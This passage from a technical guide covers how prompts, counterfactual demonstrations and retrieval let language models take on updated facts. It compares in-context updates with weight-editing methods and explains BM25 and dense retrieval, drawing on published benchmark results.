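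Zhou and colleagues tested the prompts on passages that contradict the model's memorised answer and on passages that don't contain the answer, where the model should decline to give one. They found that opinion-based prompts and counterfactual demonstrations were the most effective. The finding on demonstrations agrees with the GPT-3 results, and opinion-based prompts add a technique that needs no examples.

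Opinion-based wording suits extraction, where a program pulls out what a document states and checks separately whether it is true. It is less suitable when a person reads the output, because the model may add "according to the reporter" to a fact that the builder wants stated plainly. In a longer conversation, the model may also keep treating the old answer as true and the new one as somebody's belief. It is sensible to ask the opinion-based question in an internal step and then put the extracted answer into the final text.

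### Instruction-tuned models without demonstrations

A model trained to follow written instructions may not need examples of conflict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, tested this with FLAN-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. They took 1,024 changed facts from CounterFact, a collection for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and stored them outside the model as short sentences, such as one naming a new president. For each question, a retriever selected the five most relevant sentences and put them in the prompt.

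With the sentences in the prompt but no demonstrations, the model gave the new answer to 98.4% of the questions about changed facts. It had given none of these answers before any edits. But only 24.5% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same when the sentences were added.

Chen and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first reads the retrieved sentences and either answers or replies "unanswerable". If it replies "unanswerable", it gets the question again in a second prompt without any retrieved sentences. The share of successful updates was now 96.9%, and 96.8% of the unrelated answers stayed the same. The option to decline lowered the share of successful updates by only 1.5 percentage points. In their preliminary tests, the exact word for declining had little effect as long as the meaning was the same.

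The 98.4% is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 85.4%. Chen and colleagues filtered out badly worded and mislabelled questions, but not facts that FLAN-T5-XL had never learned, so in many cases the model may have had no memorised answer to replace. They also used a short statement of the new fact as evidence, rather than an edited Wikipedia paragraph.

Instruction training made a clear difference. Even with demonstrations, the ordinary T5-XL scored only about half as high as the instruction-tuned version on a measure that combines successful updates with unchanged answers to unrelated questions. Most of the gap came from the unrelated questions. GPT-3.5 also scored lower than FLAN-T5, partly because its conversational replies failed an exact-match test even when they contained the right answer.

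### Telling the model which source to use

The newest direct test of such instructions is in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 PopQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, with the same false sentence in the prompt both times. The sentence simply stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

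One version of the prompt told the model to answer only from the document and added "Do not use any prior knowledge." The other told it to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With the first prompt, all five models gave the document's false answer essentially every time. They still gave it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

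Those percentages leave out replies that matched neither the document nor the model's own answer. This isn't obvious from the headline figures, but a breakdown by how well known the subject was makes it possible to work out. Llama 4 Maverick gave the document's answer to 19 of 34 obscure questions, 13 of 33 intermediate ones and 9 of 33 well-known ones, a total of 41 out of 100. The published rate is 50.6%, which is 41 out of 81, so 19 replies must be missing from the calculation. The same reasoning accounts for all five rates and gives the following counts for the instruction to use the model's own knowledge:

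| Model | Document's answer | Own answer | Neither | Published rate of following the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 70.8% |

The instruction stopped GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini from repeating the false sentence in about 95% of cases. It less often restored the answer they would have given without the false sentence, and nearly half of Gemini's replies matched neither that answer nor the false one. Some of these replies may be refusals or give a third name. Others could be scoring errors, because the scorer looked for matching words of at least six characters and could miss short surnames.

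The result under the document-only instruction matters most to someone who wants updates, but it needs a baseline. Jeripity Venkata also put a false sentence in front of 450 PopQA questions with no instruction about which source to prefer. Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 97.6%, DeepSeek about 96% and Llama about 85%. The document-only instruction therefore had little room to improve the first three models and mattered most for Llama, but it is still an easy precaution.

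These conflicts were easy because a single flat statement has no leftover details that point to the old answer, and no other text competes with it. Many of the false statements also replaced answers that were already wrong, and perhaps only guesses, since the models answered between 40% and 62% of the 450 questions correctly without a document. Other parts of the same study found that models were less likely to change their answer when the subject was famous and they had already committed to one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and the result may not carry over to them unchanged.

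### Choosing between instructions and demonstrations

For a current instruction-tuned model, a written instruction is a better starting point than demonstrations. It takes a minute to write, and the tests on FLAN-T5 and the five 2026 models suggest it will be enough for short, clear passages. Demonstrations are needed for base models and for any model that keeps a large share of its old answers despite the instruction.

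Sixteen demonstrations with 200-token passages add 3,200 tokens to every question. At $8 per million input tokens, that costs $2,560 for 100,000 questions, compared with $32 for a 40-token instruction. The difference will be smaller if the provider discounts text repeated at the start of each prompt, or if four demonstrations work as well as sixteen. Si and colleagues used sixteen in all their updating tests, so their results don't show how many are necessary.

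Instructions can also have too strong an effect. Si and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions contain the answer, while others give too little information, so the right response is that the answer can't be determined. When the prompt included eight demonstrations that wrongly chose the stereotyped answer to questions without enough information, GPT-3 answered only 2.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 97.3% of those that contained the answer.

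Adding an instruction to treat people equally and to choose the "unknown" option when information was lacking raised accuracy on the undecidable questions to 96.6%. But accuracy on the decidable ones fell to 51.5%, because the model now declined to answer many questions it could have answered. Eight balanced demonstrations, without the instruction, scored 96.8% on the undecidable questions and 76.0% on the decidable ones. The comparison was not quite fair, since the prompt with the instruction also contained misleading examples. Still, it shows that even a base model can respond strongly to an instruction, and that examples of both cases showed the model when to choose "unknown" better than the instruction did. An instruction to use only the passage could go wrong in a similar way, with the model declining to answer whenever the passage implies the answer without stating it.

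Demonstrations can come from a different subject area than the real questions. On a group of reading tasks, GPT-3 reached an F1 of 77.2 with eight demonstrations, whether they came from the question set it was answering or from other sets. Those passages did not contradict the model's memory, so it is worth checking that this also holds for updates. If it does, a system can use one carefully written set of demonstrations for all its questions.

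The order of examples may matter when a prompt mixes several kinds, so it may help to shuffle them. In another of Si and colleagues' bias experiments, about which person a pronoun refers to, shuffling the examples left a gap of 8.1 points between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. Putting all the examples of one type at the end widened the gap to 13.2 or 21.0 points, depending on the type.

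### A worked prompt

The prompt below combines an instruction with two counterfactual demonstrations. It uses the same questions as the few-shot example near the beginning, whose demonstrations did nothing to favour the passage over memorised answers.

```
Answer each question from the passage directly above it.
If the passage contradicts what you know, follow the passage.
If the passage does not answer the question, write "unanswerable".
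Give only the answer.
```

Passage: Middlemarch is a novel by Anthony Trollope, set in the
Midlands around 1830.
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: Anthony Trollope

Passage: The Loire passes through Vienna and Budapest on its way to
the Black Sea.
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Answer: the Loire

Passage: Elizabeth II died at Balmoral on 8 September 2022.
Her eldest son succeeded her as Charles III.
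Question: Who is the monarch of the United Kingdom?
Answer:
```

Both demonstrations use facts that almost any model has memorised, so each passage conflicts with a memorised answer. For the model, an altered passage about an obscure village would be no different from an ordinary passage with new information. The short answers in the demonstrations set the output format. If the model outputs "unanswerable", the program can send the question again without a passage, as Chen and colleagues do.

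To decide how much of this prompt a particular model needs, it is best to begin with the least and add to it:

1. Run the instruction alone on about 300 questions with memorised answers and contradicting passages, and count the retained, updated and other answers.
2. If many answers fall under "other", read a sample before changing anything. Full sentences and extra titles are formatting problems, and a firmer request for short answers or a few examples will usually fix them.
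3. If the retained share is still too high, add two to four counterfactual demonstrations and run the same questions again. Go up to sixteen only if the figures keep improving.
4. Try the opinion-based wording on the questions that still fail.

Suppose the instruction alone gives 36 retained, 240 updated and 24 other answers. The update share is 80% and the memorization ratio is 36 / 276, or 13%. With four demonstrations, the counts change to 9, 276 and 15, which raises the update share to 92% and lowers the ratio to about 3%. With 300 questions, the margin of error on a 92% update share is about three percentage points, so the rise from 80% is real, but a further rise to 93% could easily be chance.

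Counterfactual demonstrations put false statements into every prompt, and this kind of test will not reveal what happens when a user asks about one of them. Asked who wrote Middlemarch, for example, the finished system could answer Trollope. Demonstrations based on facts that changed after the model's cutoff avoid this problem because their passages are true but still contradict the model's memory. However, they take longer to collect and need replacing when a newer model has already learned the changes.

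## Limiting an update to the right questions and carrying it through further reasoning

An update should change every answer it is relevant to and no others. If a prompt includes the news that Charles III has succeeded Elizabeth II, a model should change its answer about whose portrait appears on new British coins, but not about who reigns in Norway. Most of the tests described so far only had questions about the fact in the passage, so a model that took every answer from the passage would have passed them.

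### Success rate and drawdown

Si and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could limit an update to the right questions. They used FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, and zsRE, a set of short factual questions, both taken from research on weight editing. For each FEVER claim, they reversed GPT-3's verdict and put a sentence supporting the reversed verdict in the prompt. GPT-3 judged about 85% of comparable claims correctly, so most of these updates were probably false. For zsRE, they used a new answer that a smaller model had given and GPT-3 had not.

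The **success rate** is the share of updated questions that the model answers with the new answer when they are reworded. **Drawdown** is the drop in accuracy on unrelated questions caused by the update.

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations of up to three kinds. Here is an invented example of each:

```
Original example
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: George Eliot

Relevant update
Update: Anthony Trollope is the author of Middlemarch.
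Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: Anthony Trollope

Irrelevant update
Update: Anthony Trollope is the author of Middlemarch.
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Answer: the Danube
```

| Demonstrations | Question set | Success rate | Accuracy on unrelated questions | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | FEVER | 44.2% | 85.1% → 84.9% | 0.2 points |
| Original only | zsRE | 92.9% | 40.0% → 39.7% | 0.3 points |
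| Original and relevant | FEVER | 100.0% | 83.9% → 48.6% | 35.3 points |
| Original and relevant | zsRE | 99.9% | 39.7% → 11.6% | 28.1 points |
| All three kinds | FEVER | 99.9% | 84.0% → 83.5% | 0.5 points |
| All three kinds | zsRE | 98.8% | 40.6% → 40.1% | 0.5 points |

When the prompt contained only original examples, with none showing an update, GPT-3 kept its old verdict on more than half of the FEVER claims but accepted most of the zsRE updates. Perhaps it did better on zsRE because it could copy the new answer from the update. A FEVER update doesn't contain the word "true" or "false", so the model has to compare two sentences to work out the verdict.

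Demonstrations with relevant updates raised the success rate to about 100%, but GPT-3 then applied updates to unrelated inputs too. Its accuracy on unrelated FEVER claims fell to 48.6%, about chance level. On zsRE, GPT-3 lost about seven in ten of its correct answers, but the drop in accuracy looks smaller because it had few correct answers to begin with.

In that mix, every demonstration that contains an update takes its answer from the update. The demonstrations therefore fit a rule of always answering from the update just as well as a rule of answering from it only when it concerns the question. A demonstration with an irrelevant update fits only the second rule, because the memorised answer is still right.

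Suppose a system places an update before each of 1,000 zsRE-like questions, 50 of which concern it. With original and relevant examples, all 50 updates should succeed, but about 267 of the other 950 answers would go from right to wrong. With all three kinds of examples, about 49 updates should succeed and the net loss would be about five answers.

Drawdown can miss some of the damage, because a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. On zsRE, about 60% of GPT-3's answers were wrong before any update. The measure Chen and colleagues used, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, would count those changes too.

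### Comparison with weight editing

Si and colleagues report no weight-editing scores to compare with their own. The nearest comparison covers three editing methods, but on smaller models and different questions. ROME changes the weights of one layer where a fact seems to be stored, MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and MEND trains a second network to compute the changes.

Editing a model's weights can succeed as often as prompting. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled 96.2% of edited facts after MEMIT, 88.3% after ROME and 73.2% after MEND.

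Side effects are a bigger problem. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) compared ROME with a single sentence in the prompt beginning "Imagine that". After changing one fact about a subject, Cohen and colleagues asked about other facts that should have stayed the same, such as a person's birthplace after a change of mother. They used only questions the model had answered correctly before, so the scores measure how many answers stayed correct.

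| Model | Subject of the edit | ROME | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | Random | 50.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | Popular | 50.8% | 74.4% |
| LLaMA (7 billion parameters) | Random | 38.9% | 69.6% |
| LLaMA | Popular | 20.6% | 78.0% |

The sentence in the prompt did less damage in all four cases, but the models still lost between 22% and 38% of the correct answers. These losses are much larger than the half-point drawdown for GPT-3. The models were weaker than GPT-3, and the prompt contained no irrelevant examples. The questions were also harder to separate from the update because they concerned the same subject, whereas Si and colleagues drew their unrelated questions at random.

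It therefore makes sense to include near misses among the irrelevant examples, such as the update about Middlemarch followed by the question "Who wrote Adam Bede?", whose answer is still George Eliot. A model that passes the Vienna example but fails this one may have learned only to look for a shared name or topic.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually changes others, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. For example, Elizabeth I of England was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn. If a test update makes Catherine of Aragon her mother, Elizabeth's half-sister Mary I becomes her full sister, because Mary was Catherine's daughter. Elizabeth's maternal grandmother becomes Isabella I of Castile, but Elizabeth's birthplace stays the same.

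Cohen and colleagues generated such questions automatically from Wikidata. For 54 relations, they listed by hand which other relations depend on each one and wrote rules for computing the new answers, such as the rule that siblings share a mother. Their dataset, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 questions each. Half of the edits are real facts that changed after July 2022, and the others are false statements about random or popular subjects. The table shows how text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, performed with the "Imagine that" prompt. The example questions in the table are invented.

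| Kind of question | Example after the update | New answer | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Was Mary I Elizabeth's full sister or half-sister? | Full sister | 33.3% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Two steps, update first | Who was Elizabeth's maternal grandmother? | Isabella I | 100% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Two steps, update last | Who was the mother of Mary I's successor? | Catherine | 91.3% | 89.7% | 65.6% |
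| Another name | Who was the Virgin Queen's mother? | Catherine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unaffected fact | Where was Elizabeth born? | Greenwich | 73.1% | 100% | 83.8% |

GPT-3 did well on two-step questions but badly on questions about an update's logical consequences. In a two-step question, it can replace "Elizabeth's mother" with "Catherine of Aragon" and then recall a fact about Catherine. The question about Mary, which tests a logical consequence, doesn't mention a mother, so the model first has to infer that the update is relevant.

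Some of the failures were refusals. GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of 100 questions about logical consequences, and the much smaller LLaMA declined 28%. LLaMA also scored higher than GPT-3 on these questions for popular subjects, at 57.2%. Refusals are worth counting separately, because a firmer instruction might fix them but would not help a model that draws the wrong conclusion.

Weight editing generally did worse, averaging between 38% and 66% across models and subsets. The "Imagine that" prompt beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Logical consequences were harder to update for popular subjects, which have many more connected facts. After a ROME edit, GPT-J correctly answered 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

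Researchers disagree about which kind of consequence is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical consequences, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) names two-step questions. Results for GPT-2 suggest that the answer depends on the editing method. MEND did better on logical consequences (39.1%) than on the two kinds of two-step question (17.0% and 13.6%), while ROME did worse on logical consequences (26.5%) than on either kind of two-step question (about 38% for both).

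Logical consequences seem to be the main weakness of updates in a prompt, and a developer can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the consequences out. For example, a system that stores the change of mother can also store "Mary I was Elizabeth's full sister". This is practical for relations with a few known rules, such as family ties or office holders, but nobody can list every consequence of an important event.

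### Longer chains of facts

MQuAKE tests models on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain goes from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar and Emeryville. Two false edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

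Zhong and colleagues found that weight editing did badly on such questions. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly. After MEMIT, it gave the new answer to only 7.0%, even though it recalled every fact in the chain 91.3% of the time. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning raised this to 11.8%, and ROME did best with 19.9%. These scores are generous because Zhong and colleagues worded each question three ways and counted it as correct if the model got any of them right.

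Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights alone and stores the edits as sentences outside the model. It handles the WALL-E question one step at a time:

1. The model writes the first sub-question, "Who created WALL-E?", and answers from memory, "Andrew Stanton".
2. A retriever finds the stored sentence closest to the sub-question. It names James Watt, which contradicts the answer, so the model replaces it.
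3. The model asks who employed James Watt and answers "the University of Glasgow". The closest stored sentence doesn't contradict this, so the answer stays.
4. The model asks where the university has its headquarters and answers "Glasgow". A stored sentence contradicts this, and the final answer becomes "Beijing".

The contradiction check does the same job as irrelevant demonstrations, because the retriever always returns something, even when no edit applies.

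With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, almost as many as before the edits. GPT-3.5 answered 52.1% correctly, but only 30.9% when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions at once. On a separate set of real changes, mostly new holders of political offices, a GPT-3.5 model scored 91.1% with one edit in the store and 85.5% with the edits for all 1,868 questions. This smaller loss suggests that a production system with a large store of true updates may do better than the counterfactual results imply.

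Some older MQuAKE scores are unreliable. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in the original subset of 3,000 questions, edits made for some questions invalidated the reference answers to 998 others. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024, and the figures above come from the corrected version. When several updates are tested together, each expected answer has to take all of them into account.

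### Newer models and true updates

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use correct information in longer reasoning. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions on Wikidata facts from September 2025, 500 on programming and 500 on mathematics. A typical question depends on four or five facts. They first asked each model about every fact ten times. If the model's most frequent answer was wrong, they counted the fact as unknown and added it to the prompt for the main question.

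The table shows the share of correct final answers without and with the missing facts.

| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion parameters) | 26.8% → 91.6% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 85.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |

On Wikidata questions, true updates helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3 greatly but Llama hardly at all. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen-3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 90.9%. Programming scores barely changed for any model, partly because the models had already memorised more of the facts. Correct information about how a function works also doesn't guarantee a working program. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of the programming problems but produced a correct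 program with them in only 40.6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that supplying updated facts can make answers worse, but when they only added the facts after the question, every decline was within the margin of error. Scores fell more clearly with other methods, such as letting small Qwen-3 models reason at length, which cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on Wikidata questions from 90.9% to 51.2%.

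A model can give the correct final answer without using the update. For example, when asked where the president's spouse was born, it may reason from a former president and still be right because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Feng and colleagues therefore also checked whether the written reasoning supported every required fact. GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7% of the Wikidata questions correctly but passed both checks on only 70.8%. Some of the gap may come from steps that the model took correctly but didn't write down.

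Irrelevant updates harmed small models most. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions, the share passing both checks fell from 83.6% to 22.2% for the smallest Qwen-3 model and from 77.7% to 51.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Selecting a few updates for each question is worthwhile with a small model, even if the whole list would fit in the prompt.

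### Premises that contradict common knowledge

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found much weaker results on questions about cause and effect. They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about a further effect, for which guessing would score 50%.

| What the premise does | Example | Accuracy |
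|---|---|---|
| Confirms prior knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts prior knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

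Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning it on 160 examples raised accuracy on new information to about 90%, but barely helped with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy makes production models less likely to reason from a false premise.

Some of the errors may come from the questions. The premise about deserts doesn't settle whether rain keeps its ordinary effects on plants, and the models were invited to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a reader could defend either answer. The near-chance score is also far below GPT-4.1-mini's 93.7% on updated Wikidata facts. Replacing one office holder with another changes little else, whereas a premise that reverses a familiar cause conflicts with much of what the model has learned. The result is therefore more a reason for caution with hypothetical scenarios than with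 routine corrections.

Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, to rule out the effects of factuality training. They then fine-tuned them on three kinds of question, which these examples illustrate:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak in Paris?
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

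The models soon learned to repeat the place named in the premise. This gives the right answer to the second question ("Italy") and the wrong one to the third ("Canada"). The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although a third of the fine-tuning examples contained one. Accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds only when Yamin and colleagues mixed such examples into the original training.

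GPT-3 had learned from a handful of demonstrations to ignore irrelevant updates, but its task was easier because an update about Middlemarch has no obvious connection with a question about Vienna. The second and third questions above are both about the Eiffel Tower, and a model can tell which premise matters only after recalling that the tower is in Paris. A low drawdown on random questions doesn't show that a model can make this distinction.

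### Supplying a step of the reasoning

People can also correct a model by giving it part of the reasoning. Si and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA questions that other researchers had split into two sub-questions. They compared ordinary prompting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning steps, and then added human-written steps for the test question itself.

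| Prompt | Exact match on the full question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 28.1 |
| Chain of thought | 25.2% | 35.2 |
| Chain of thought and a human-written first sub-question | 30.0% | 42.3 |
| The same, with the correct answer to that sub-question | 44.3% | 59.0 |

GPT-3 could continue from a step it had not written. It got the first intermediate answer right 30.3% of the time when it produced its own reasoning, and 44.2% of the time when it was given the human-written sub-question. Some of the difference may come from valid chains of reasoning that began with a different step, but the final answers improved too.

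In the last condition, the prompt contains the answer to the first sub-question, so the model only has to answer the second. GPT-3 scored 43.3% by exact match and 58.4 by F1 when asked only the second sub-question, almost the same as the 44.3% and 59.0 in the table. The increase from 30.0% therefore doesn't show better reasoning, since the model had one fewer fact to find.

The experiment does show that GPT-3 used the supplied answers. Its own first answer failed the exact-match test in about 56% of cases, and its final score could hardly have risen by 14 points if it had kept reasoning from those answers. But the supplied answers were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3 would have detected a false one, or how often it would have carried the error through to its final answer.

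### Finding the step that fails

When an updated system gets a two-step question wrong, testing each step separately helps locate the error. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does this for weight edits by scoring the edited step, the unedited step and the full question. The same method works for updates in a prompt.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 two-step questions with the update in the prompt. It answers the edited step correctly in 190 questions and the unedited step in 180. If the errors are independent, it should get both steps right in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of questions, or 171. For GPT-3 on HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 0.401 × 0.433 = 17.4%, close to the 18.0% it scored with standard prompting.

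If the model answers about 170 full questions correctly, better reasoning prompts will add little. If it answers only 120, it has the separate facts but isn't combining them, and the first thing to try is making it write and answer sub-questions. A low score on the edited step means the update isn't taking effect, so the demonstrations or the instruction need improving. If the score is low on the unedited step, the model is missing a second fact, and the prompt needs evidence for that too. Finding it may take several rounds of search.

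## Finding evidence and adding it to the prompt

The tests described so far begin with the right passage already in the prompt. A working system has to find it first, often among millions of others. Developers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it has four steps:

1. Split the collection into short passages.
2. Score each passage for its relevance to the question.
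3. Keep the k passages with the highest scores.
4. Put them in the prompt, in front of the question.

To find evidence, *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) splits the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million blocks of 100 words and puts the article's title in front of each. The title helps because a block from the middle of an article may refer to its subject only as "she" or "the company". Equal blocks worked better than the articles' own paragraphs, and overlapping blocks brought no advantage. Adding ten blocks to the prompt takes roughly 1,300 tokens, which costs about one cent per question at $8 per million tokens.

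### Scoring by shared words

BM25, a formula from the 1980s and 1990s that search engines still use, gives a passage points for every word it shares with the question. A word earns more if few passages contain it. It also earns more if it occurs several times in the passage, though each repetition adds less than the one before. Long passages earn less per match because they contain more words of every kind. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) writes the formula like this:

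score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(w, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ]

IDF(w) = log[ (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5) + 1 ]

The sum runs over the words w of the question Q. f(w, D) is the number of times w occurs in passage D, |D| is the length of the passage, and avgdl is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n(w) is the number that contain w. The constant k₁, typically 1.5, controls the effect of repetition, and b, typically 0.75, controls the effect of length.

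Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages, of which 9 contain "monarch" and 950 contain "the". With natural logarithms, the IDF is 4.66 for "monarch" and 0.05 for "the", so "monarch" counts about 90 times as much. In a passage of average length, "monarch" adds 4.66 points if it occurs once and 7.76 if it occurs three times. In a passage twice as long, one occurrence adds 3.21 points.

BM25 can't find a passage that shares no words with the question. The two-sentence passage about the British succession in the earlier prompts shares none with "Who is the monarch of the United Kingdom?", so it scores zero, while an outdated passage that calls Elizabeth II the monarch of the United Kingdom scores highly.

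### Dense retrieval

A dense retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares them. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors even if they share no words. Karpukhin and colleagues built the dense retriever DPR from two copies of the small language model BERT, one for questions and one for passages. Each vector has 768 numbers. DPR scores a passage by the dot product of its vector and the question's vector, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results.

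The system can compute all the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the question when a user asks it. For 21 million passages, the vectors take up about 65 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

Training starts from questions paired with a passage that answers them. For each question q, the procedure compares the score of the right passage p⁺ with the scores of n wrong ones and computes a contrastive loss:

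L = −log [ e^s(q, p⁺) / ( e^s(q, p⁺) + e^s(q, p₁⁻) + … + e^s(q, pₙ⁻) ) ]

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the question about the British monarch has the vector (2, 1). The succession passage starts at (1, 0), a passage about the Norwegian monarchy is at (0.5, 1) and one about Austrian rivers is at (0, 1). Their dot products with the question are 2, 2 and 1, so the softmax gives the succession passage a 42% share and the loss is 0.86. If training moves that passage to (1.5, 1), its dot product rises to 4 and its share to 84%, and the loss falls to 0.17. In practice, training changes the encoders' weights, which moves every vector a little.

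The wrong passages used in training affect what the retriever learns. For each question, DPR uses the passages for the other questions in the same training batch, which need no extra encoding, plus one "hard" passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer. When DPR started from a general language model, 1,000 training questions were enough for it to beat BM25 on Natural Questions.

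Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained a retriever called Contriever without labelled questions. They treated two random stretches of the same document as a matching pair and stretches of other documents as wrong passages. This helps when nobody has written questions for a collection of documents.

The table shows recall at 20 in the tests by Karpukhin and colleagues. The last column gives results for the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product.

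| Question set | BM25 | DPR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

BM25 did best on SQuAD, probably because the questions reuse many of the paragraphs' words. The table also understates BM25's performance. Izacard and colleagues cite a later run in which it reached 76.4% on TriviaQA, three points behind DPR and ahead of Contriever's 74.2%.

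Combining dense retrieval with BM25 is a sensible starting point for a new collection. Dense retrieval handles queries that users phrase in their own words, and BM25 handles part numbers, error codes and rare names, which a dense retriever may never have seen in training.

### GPT-3 with retrieved passages

Si and colleagues used Contriever to find Wikipedia passages for each question and put the top five or ten before the question in code-davinci-002's prompt. The table gives exact-match scores and the retriever's recall.

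| Question set | No passages | Five passages | Recall at 5 | Ten passages | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.6% | 43.3% | 61.8% | 44.2% | 70.5% |
| TriviaQA | 73.6% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| SQuAD | 20.2% | 31.7% | 48.8% | 34.0% | 57.7% |

Retrieval helped on all three sets, but only slightly on the two where GPT-3 already knew more of the answers.

On Natural Questions, the ten passages contained the right answer for 70.5% of the questions, and GPT-3 answered 44.2% correctly. So for at least 26.3% of the questions (70.5 − 44.2), the answer was in the prompt and GPT-3 didn't give it. The share is higher if GPT-3 answered some questions from memory when the passages lacked the answer. For example, if it got a fifth of the other 29.5% right this way, the share would be about 32%. On SQuAD, the minimum is 23.7%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered more questions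 correctly than had the answer in their passages, so the subtraction gives no minimum. It shows only that for at least 0.9% of the questions, GPT-3 gave a correct answer that was not in the passages.

Increasing the number of passages from five to ten raised recall on Natural Questions by 8.7 points but exact match by only 0.9. Finding more answers helped little when the model used so few of those already in its prompt.

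Some of the 26.3% isn't due to how the model reads the passages. A passage can contain the right name or year in a sentence unrelated to the question, and exact match rejects some correct answers. The recall figures are also unexpectedly high. Izacard and colleagues report a recall at 5 of 47.8% for Contriever on Natural Questions, and *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) reproduced it at 48.9%, compared with 61.8% in the GPT-3 experiment. Si and colleagues may have used the version of Contriever further trained on labelled search questions, or counted matches differently. With the lower figures, the minimum loss for five passages would be about 5% instead of 18.5%.

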